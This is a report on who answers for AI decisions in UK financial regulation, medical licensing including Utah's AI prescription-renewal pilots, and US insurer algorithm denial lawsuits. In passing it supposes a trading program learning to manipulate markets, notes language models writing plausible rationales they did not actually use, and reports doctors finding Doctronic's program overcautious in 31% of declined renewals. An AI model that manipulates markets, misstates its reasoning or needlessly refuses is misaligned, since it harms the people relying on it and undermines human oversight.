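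In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It did not say that he had caused the technical faults or acted dishonestly.

SABIS depended on many other suppliers and had little experience of managing so many in the UK. When the project fell behind and TSB drew up a new plan, Abarca did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. Shortly before the move, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. That confirmation relied on assurances from suppliers, some of which described what the suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca did not do enough to check whether the confirmation was reliable.

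A head of operations who accepts an AI supplier's letter saying that a claims model is "ready for production", without asking what the supplier tested or whose underlying model it uses, is in much the same position as Abarca was with SABIS. The FCA seems to have this in mind. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator sees a risk of firms relying too much on these suppliers. Addleshaw Goddard draws a similar lesson from past enforcement cases, that managers should think about what a tool is for, learn what it depends on, examine how the firm tests and approves it, and then check how it performs.

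The comparison with TSB is limited because its platform failed in public within hours, and more rigorous preparation might well have exposed the weaknesses. A claims model can pass every test and then fail on a kind of claim that nobody thought to include. Addleshaw Goddard adds that detailed checks may not be realistic if the supplier keeps its model secret. That is true, but it is not a complete defence, because a manager who cannot examine a product can decline to buy it, or use it only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

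### Right in 95% of cases

Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot and made decisions much faster. Advisers have warned that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody can yet overcome. The firm adds imperfect safeguards. Once the tool is running, the average wait falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

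If the firm is the home insurer and handles 10,000 claims a year, 9,500 customers get the usual answer about four weeks sooner and 500 suffer, for example because the tool wrongly rejects their claims for flood repairs.

The manager has a respectable defence because he or she had evidence, took advice and put safeguards in place, and no supplier could have removed the remaining risk. Doing nothing would also have caused harm, because a family with a flooded kitchen suffers during a month's wait. The test in the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules is "personal culpability", which depends on whether the conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard. The manager chose to use the tool but did not intend the harm. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that this manager was not culpable, but calls the matter "arguable" under the current regime.

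The case against the manager is stronger than it first appears. On these figures, the tool either reaches the same decision as the old process sooner or reaches a much worse one, so speed is its only justification. The warning also made some harm foreseeable, and the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. That makes it easier for the regulator to prove a breach by the firm, which it must do before it can use section 66A.

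If the tool fails in 5% of cases, a pilot of 200 ordinary claims should contain about ten failures, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 20,000. A pilot that "tested well" was therefore probably very small, left out the claims that the tool gets wrong, or measured speed but not accuracy. The manager approved the tool on the strength of that pilot and ought to know which of these explanations is correct.

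The manager could also have used the tool differently. Suppose it refuses 2,000 of 10,000 claims a year, and all 500 failures are among those refusals. The insurer could still let the tool pay the other 8,000 claims in two days and have staff decide the 2,000 it would refuse, which is a fifth of their old workload. A manager who rejected this option for a good reason might avoid punishment, but one who never considered it would struggle to show that the safeguards were reasonable.

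Approving the tool was probably not a punishable fault, provided that somebody checked the pilot's answers. The manager's later response matters more, because the duty covers breaches that continue as well as those that occur. If staff re-examined 100 of the tool's decisions at random in the first month, they would find five failures on average, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. With a sample of only 20, the chance of missing the problem would be about 36%. Finding the problem therefore takes little work, as long as a reviewer can recognise a bad decision on seeing it. A manager who learned of the failures in February and restricted the tool in March has a good defence, but one who was still waiting for the supplier's next version in September does not, nor does one who arranged no checks and learned of the failures from a newspaper.

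### The argument over guidance in 2026

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Witnesses had told the committee that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools. There was also evidence that fear of personal liability might be putting firms off using AI.

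TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a lobby group's response to an FCA engagement paper, reports that members wanted clarity about how the regime applies to particular uses of AI. Some favoured non-binding worked examples, while others wanted any clarification to address a clearly defined problem, supported by evidence. That caution makes sense because worked examples tend to become checklists. A manager can follow a checklist written in 2026 and still be careless with the AI that firms use in 2028. But a manager who can lose a career for falling below a standard has a fair claim to know roughly what that standard is.

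In his July review for the FCA, Sheldon Mills assessed how the senior managers' regime works in each of the five human roles he describes. The middle column applies these roles to the home insurer.

| Human's role | What happens to a claim | How well a senior manager's accountability works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A claims handler asks the AI to summarise the policy, then decides | Well, because a human directly oversees the task |
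| Collaborator | The handler and the AI work through the claim together | Well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends an answer and the handler decides | Well, though the handler may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares a payment or refusal and the handler authorises it | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | The AI settles claims within set limits while staff monitor the results | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and real control is hard to prove |

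Holding the handler responsible therefore becomes harder to justify when the handler only approves decisions, and much harder when the handler only observes them. Unlike a pilot or a trader, a senior manager usually had a say in how far to automate, and so is partly responsible for the loss of control. This makes the manager less of a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The argument is less convincing for a manager who inherited the system from a predecessor.

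Mills doubts that adding a human reviewer is enough. He calls human oversight "not a simple safeguard", since reviewers may have too much to read, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. A head of claims who has a person review every refusal may therefore not have taken a reasonable step. The firm also has to decide what the reviewer sees and how to record disagreement. More broadly, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that regulators must keep asking whether rules that don't distinguish between technologies remain sufficient as AI improves, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

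Mills nonetheless wants to keep the regime. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) highlights one of his reasons, which is that a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, while a personal threat to its executives is harder to budget for. No firm that responded to Mills asked for the accountability model to change. He also expects technology to help somewhat, because future models may be less opaque and better testing tools could make reasonable steps easier to take. In the meantime, he recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took such steps.

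The FCA had already ruled out new regulations for AI and promised examples instead. It published these on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability as one of three main topics, alongside the treatment of customers and operational resilience. On 24 November, the FCA published another page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), about *AI agents*, which carry out tasks instead of only recommending them. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the page's central message is that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses such agents.

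That message makes clear who answers for an agent, but not how much care is enough. The lawyer David Rundle complained in November that the October findings did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). An example of good practice describes what a careful firm did, but a manager who did half as much cannot tell from it whether that was a breach. Other lawyers warn that the FCA may turn to enforcement after detecting failings at more than 200 firms, according to Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

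The complaint is partly right. Managers can already learn from Abarca's case and the older guidance that they should test, monitor, keep records and question suppliers, and a manager who did none of this would have little reason to blame the FCA for being vague. But neither source sets a tolerable error rate. A head of claims would know that somebody must count the tool's failures, but not whether 5% is too many when the waiting time has fallen by four weeks. A general limit would be of little use, because paying 5% of claimants slightly too little is very different from leaving 5% of families in flooded houses. The FCA could still say what it expects managers to weigh and how soon it expects them to switch the tool off.

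The government was meanwhile trying to make the regime cheaper to run. In July 2025 the Treasury, FCA and PRA proposed approving managers faster, requiring advance approval for fewer jobs, and replacing the statutory certification requirements with more flexible rules. The regulators planned to finalise a first set of changes in mid-2026. The proposals did not change the duty to take reasonable steps. A shorter list of approved jobs could still matter for AI, because the duty in section 66A applies only to senior managers. If the head of claims were no longer on the list, the regulator would have to look to someone more senior who knew less about claims.

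International bodies have not filled the gap. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for firms adopting AI. Its recommendations do not bind firms, and Mills observes that such bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards. The recommendations may still affect individual managers, since a regulator arguing about what was reasonable could cite them as a published list of what careful firms do.

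### Other countries

Ireland has the closest copy of the British regime. Since July 2024, senior executives at banks, insurers and some investment firms have had a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas listed in their statements of responsibilities. The Central Bank of Ireland can fine individuals up to €1 million and disqualify them. A 2023 act also lets it pursue individuals for their own misconduct without first proving a breach by the firm, which could help when an AI tool has caused harm but it is unclear whether the firm broke a rule.

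Australia relies more on withholding pay. Its Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Executives register with the regulators and must take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious breaches. The regulators can disqualify an executive who fails in this duty, but the executive does not face a direct fine for it. The firm generally has to hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years and reduce it after a failure. This suits software whose faults take a long time to surface, because an executive who approves a claims tool and leaves after a year still has money at stake when policyholders start to complain.

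Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has made firms name a *manager-in-charge* for each of eight core functions, including information technology. In November 2024 it issued a circular on AI language models, in which it treats investment recommendations as a high-risk use and expects a human to check the output before it reaches the client. Mills has doubts about this safeguard, but it is more promising to have one person check one recommendation than to have a handler click through hundreds of claims.

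Singapore's rules are the lightest of the four. Under guidelines in force since September 2021, financial firms should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and make them accountable for their staff and their business. Ignoring the guidelines is not itself an offence, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore can take it into account when it assesses a firm. In November 2025 the authority proposed further guidelines on AI, under which boards and senior management would oversee its risks.

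The United States has no general equivalent. It requires executives to certify specific matters, such as a broker's controls on market access. New York's financial regulator requires a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly statement about the firm's compliance with the regulator's cybersecurity rules. An executive can sign these statements honestly and still run the rest of the business badly, because each statement covers only its own subject.

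American securities law also lets the SEC sanction a supervisor who failed reasonably to supervise "another person" who broke the law. Supervisors have a defence if the firm had sound procedures, they followed them and they had no reason to suspect a problem. This works much like the British duty when the subordinate is a trader, but it may not cover software, because a program is not a person. If a trading program learned to manipulate the market and no employee did anything illegal, there might be no subordinate's violation for which to sanction the head of the desk. The SEC could still try to show that the firm broke the law and that the executive helped to cause the violation. The FCA has an easier job, because section 66A starts from the firm's breach and does not require an employee to have broken the law.

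## Which medical decisions must a licensed person make?

Financial regulators mostly let a program trade or give advice and then hold a person responsible, whereas medical law restricts who may do the work. Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* prohibits practising a licensed profession without a licence, and doing so in medicine is a third-degree felony, according to Counsel Stack. Other American states have similar laws, which generally treat diagnosis, treatment and prescribing as the practice of medicine. They license people who have trained and passed exams, so a program can recommend a dose of a blood thinner, but a licensed prescriber has to order it.

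British law reserves fewer medical decisions for licensed people. Anyone may offer a medical opinion, provided they do not pretend to be a registered doctor. But with limited exceptions, a pharmacist needs a prescription from an authorised prescriber, such as a doctor or a specially trained nurse, to supply a prescription-only drug. Under these rules, a program could tell a British patient she had a blood clot but could not prescribe the drug to treat it. The program's maker would probably also have to meet the rules on medical devices.

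A prescriber can order the recommended dose without thinking about it, so several governments and medical bodies have also written quite different rules for doctors who use AI.

### What the licensed person has to do

Japan's rule is mainly about who is responsible for the decision. Article 17 of its Medical Practitioners' Act allows only physicians to practise medicine, and a December 2018 health ministry notice explains how this applies to AI. According to the notice, diagnostic and treatment programs only supply information for one step of a physician's judgment, so the physician is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final judgment. If a Japanese doctor approved the dose calculated for a 154-kilogram patient, the doctor would be responsible for it under the notice, but the notice contains no instruction to check the weight.

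The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, went further in April 2024. Its statement on AI holds that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting them. A doctor could not defend a wrong dose by pointing to the software, and would fall short even with a correct dose if they approved it without a reason of their own. The statement does not bind the boards, but it shows doctors what a board may ask them.

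A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets health practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, but they must act within the scope of their licence, tell the patient, and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. That review would help if an AI note-taker had misheard the patient's weight, but it would help less in the blood-thinner case, where a person rather than AI entered the weight.

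Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, and may let it draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The ban on therapeutic communication makes sense because conversation is the treatment in therapy, and a therapist's review comes too late once the client has read the chatbot's reply. However, the law exempts self-help materials, so a company may try to sell much the same chatbot as a wellness product.

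China's rules for online healthcare, issued on a trial basis in 2022, are the strictest on prescriptions. The treating doctor must issue the prescription personally, and AI may not generate it automatically or take the doctor's place in the consultation. Elsewhere, a doctor can usually confirm a prescription that software has filled in, but the Chinese rules seem to forbid this for online patients. However, an inspector could hardly tell from the finished prescription whether the doctor chose the dose or copied it from software.

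### When a doctor can check the reasoning

In the United States, the states license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support, on four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
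2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition lets a licensed person's check replace a regulator's. If the hospital program shows its recommended dose with the patient's recorded weight, age and test results and the guideline it applied, a doctor can redo the calculation, so the program is probably exempt. If a neural network produces the dose and the screen shows nothing else, the program is a device. The FDA recommends that makers who want the exemption describe the program's inputs, logic, supporting data and known limits in plain language.

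The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. This gave makers a reason to display three doses even when only one was appropriate. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify, because a doctor with only seconds to act cannot review the recommendation.

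Software whose reasoning nobody can inspect is legal but loses the exemption, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it works. Accepting this evidence in place of an explanation is reasonable, because a dosing program that did well in a trial of 10,000 patients may be safer than one whose reasoning is clear but that has never been tested in a trial.

Language models make the test harder to apply because they can write a plausible rationale for any recommendation, even if they didn't reach it that way. This may not matter if the dose follows from the weight and guideline stated in the rationale. The danger is that the rationale may omit a relevant fact, such as the patient's kidney disease, which a doctor could miss even after checking every statement in it.

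The American exemption also depends on what the software is *intended* to let doctors do, so a program can qualify even if every doctor in the hospital approves its recommendations without reading them. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU's highest court gave weight to how heavily banks relied on the score in practice.

### A clinician who signs for the system

In England, two national standards each require a *clinical safety officer*, a role close to that of a senior manager in finance. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. The officer is a registered clinician, trained in clinical risk management, who approves the written case that the system is safe enough to use.

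For the dosing program, the officer and colleagues would list the ways it could harm a patient and rate how likely and how serious each one is. The list should include staff entering weight in pounds. They would then look for a safeguard, such as having the program flag any weight that differs from the last one by more than a fifth, and record evidence that the safeguard works. The prescriber is still responsible for the individual patient's dose, which the hospital's officer never sees.

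The officer knows more about medicine than most IT managers, but can only address hazards that somebody thinks of, and may not have the authority to refuse a program the hospital has already bought. The standards impose no personal fine like the one Carlos Abarca received after the TSB failure, so an officer who signed carelessly would mainly risk their professional registration.

### Utah lets a program renew prescriptions

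Utah is testing the effects of reducing the licensed person's role. Its Office of AI Policy can temporarily suspend rules for a particular AI product. The agency that regulates the industry must take part, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026, the office and the state's licensing division let a health company called Doctronic start using AI to renew prescriptions.

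Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although its title calls it a draft, allows the program to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The program may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle, and the program checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If not, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

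Utah has since approved a pilot for psychiatric refills and, in October 2026, one in which AI writes *first* prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, until 5 October 2027, Nolla Health's app may prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with non-severe acne. The table compares Nolla's own account of its pilot, as given in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), with the stages in Doctronic's agreement.

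| Stage | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | Two doctors must approve every prescription before the patient gets it, for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, for up to 500 patients |
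| 3 | Doctors review a monthly sample of 5–10% | A doctor reviews a monthly sample of 10%, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

A doctor in either pilot therefore goes from approving prescriptions to supervising the program that issues them. By the second stage, a patient may have taken the drug for days before a doctor sees the case.

### What the first results can tell

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the program declined to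 renew, doctors thought it overcautious 31% of the time.

For every 1,000 requests, this means about 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would have hesitated over 65 of them, and neither doctor would have approved 22 of them. Another 87 patients would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the program. This second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its program had collected. If the program had failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor reading its notes would probably not have known to ask either. The 91% figure is a better guide. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fair point in its favour by reporting that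 doctors agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with each other. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

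A first stage of 250 patients is also too small to detect rare harm. If none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That result would also show only that the program was safe with a doctor checking it. The list has around 190 drugs, so there would be little more than one patient for each. Dinsmore describes the requirement as 250 renewals for each *class* of drug, which would be a much better test than the one in the signed agreement.

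Doctronic's list includes blood thinners. The program is not allowed to set doses, so it could not have calculated the overdose in the hospital example, but it could have renewed that overdose for 90 days if a doctor had prescribed it first. In May, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the program ask patients on certain blood thinners about bruising, bleeding and planned operations before each refill, and send anyone who answered yes to a doctor. Those patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

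### A prescriber in name only

Utah waived professional discipline but left patients free to sue. The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting its program authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is as the "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. The company must cover any claims against the state offices that granted the waiver.

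Protecting the named prescriber is fair, since it would be harsh to take away a doctor's licence over a renewal the doctor never saw. But it also means that the person named on the prescription does not answer to the licensing division for it, which nearly defeats the purpose of naming a prescriber. The waiver probably does not excuse careless review in the first stage, when a doctor reviews renewals rather than only supplying a name.

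Doctronic's terms of service originally said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office objected that the company was exercising clinical judgment, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides list updated liability terms among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same piece, health law professor Michelle Mello observes that courts have not yet decided whether such a company is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

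### Are refills a clerical task?

The first argument for the pilot is that some people run out of medicine. The AI office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Fortune (2026) reports that Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, hopes to learn where AI can be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions" to cut costs and widen access.

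The death toll is a poor measure of how many deaths Doctronic can prevent. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions filled. He includes people who cannot afford their medicine in that figure, and a $4 renewal does not help them pay for the drug.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they compare the program with how refills already work without AI. The office points out in its memorandum that clinics often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that most states let pharmacists give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. Utah's pharmacists can supply 30 days' worth, or the last quantity dispensed. Some of these patients get more questions from the program than they otherwise would. Many patients never get to see a careful doctor, so it would be unreasonable to reject the program for falling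 short of one.

Doctors reply that a refill is a medical decision even when it looks like paperwork. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires someone to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

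The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board in June that a program's agreement with doctors does not by itself show that it is safe to work alone. Before doctors do less review, the college wants independent evidence on whether the program misses important problems, and clarity about who is responsible. It also worries that automation bias could make even the first-stage reviews less reliable than they appear. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer.

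Many doctors would happily give up handling refill requests, which makes it less likely that the associations are just protecting their members' work. The office concedes their main medical point in its memorandum. A doctor in an emergency department who lacks the patient's records can at least examine the patient, whereas Doctronic's program examines nobody and handles long-term conditions, for which old test results matter most. The office still decided against *requiring* access to a patient's full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or book a free video appointment, and record why anyone declines. Leaving access optional is defensible for an antihistamine but much harder to defend for a blood thinner.

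### A licence for software

Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether an AI tool can be such a practitioner and whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The exemption for decision support is unlikely to help either company once its program issues prescriptions directly, because no professional reviews the recommendation. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

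H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would resolve Gerke's question about prescribers by letting an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025, after a similar attempt in 2023. It will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would require more federal scrutiny than Doctronic's pilot has publicly had, but it does not settle who would be liable if the AI prescribed the wrong drug.

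Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services directly, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's slides describe a possible version in which a program would pass an FDA evaluation, complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring and then be regulated by the same licensing division as doctors. Losing the licence would cost the program's owner money and stop every copy of the program at once. The penalty would be hard to use because suspending a program that renews prescriptions across a whole state could leave far more people looking for a doctor in the same week than the few thousand inconvenienced by a careless doctor's suspension.

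## Can a health insurer refuse care on an algorithm's advice if a doctor signs?

The doctors in Utah's pilots check a program that renews or writes prescriptions. American health insurers also employ doctors to sign refusals of care that software has proposed. Leaked documents and lawsuits describe how some of those doctors did this.

An insurer generally pays only for *medically necessary* care, roughly meaning care that suits the patient's condition by accepted medical standards. The insurer may decide this before treatment (*prior authorisation*), during a long stay in a nursing home, or after the bill arrives. Former executives told the news organisation ProPublica that a nurse typically screens a claim before a *medical director*, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. This doctor works from the file and does not treat the patient.

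Insurers' software can match a diagnosis against a list of accepted treatments, predict how long a patient will need care, or pay a simple claim with no human involved. Automatic payment is fairly uncontroversial because a mistaken payment costs the insurer money. A mistaken refusal leaves the patient with a bill or without treatment, so American laws restrict automated refusals much more than automated approvals.

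### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", for more than a decade. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. If a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

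Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Ten minutes on each of the 300,000 files would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 25 doctors.

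Cigna had little financial reason to hire those doctors. In 2014 it was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file, and considered adding the test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Processing an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars, so reviewing each file properly would probably have cost more than it saved. If a law had required Cigna to either read the files or pay the claims, it would probably have kept paying.

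Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including claims for care that might harm the patient. He added that everyone benefits when health care costs fall and insurers refuse unneeded care. This is a reasonable argument for having a list, but it does little to justify sending patients a letter signed by a doctor who never looked at their records.

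Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received such a letter about a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. Review by a second Cigna doctor had therefore not corrected the mistake either. Few patients get as far as an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

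Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. It called the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain. In court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx does seem much simpler than a modern AI system, but that has no bearing on whether a doctor reviewed the claims.

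### Who decides when a doctor pushes the button?

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to approve or deny claims, so a doctor had made each decision. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Drozd held that the policies could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

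California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of this rule too, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling is the clearest judicial answer so far on whether a signature is enough, but Drozd had to assume the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed the claims about PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that these three plaintiffs had no such letters. The three had no evidence to the contrary.

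The other PxDx claims went ahead. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by late August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and its witnesses had started to testify. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

### A predicted date of recovery

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, concerns nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, where a refusal can end care that a patient is still receiving. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The lead plaintiff is the estate of one of these patients, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022.

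naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how much care the patient will need. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of a doctor's judgment and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is right, employees might have been formally allowed to disagree with the tool but had good reason not to. That would also count against a reviewer under the European test of meaningful involvement.

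The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this and suggests that the figure describes the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 refused patients appeal and 45 win, the other 950 refusals remain unchecked, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The figure would still be damaging, because a doctor supposedly reviewed those 45 cases before the insurer refused them.

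UnitedHealth's defence is that doctors make the decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that "qualified physicians" determine medical necessity (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). According to Optum, nH Predict only helps providers and families plan a patient's recovery, using facts such as how well the patient can move and think.

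In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those under Oregon, Minnesota and California law, because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions, and the court could compare that promise with what happened without applying any state insurance rule. This protection for patients is fragile because an insurer could weaken similar claims in future by mentioning software in its next documents.

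Tunheim also let the plaintiffs sue without finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refused care again after patients won appeals, and paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling so that no case reached a court.

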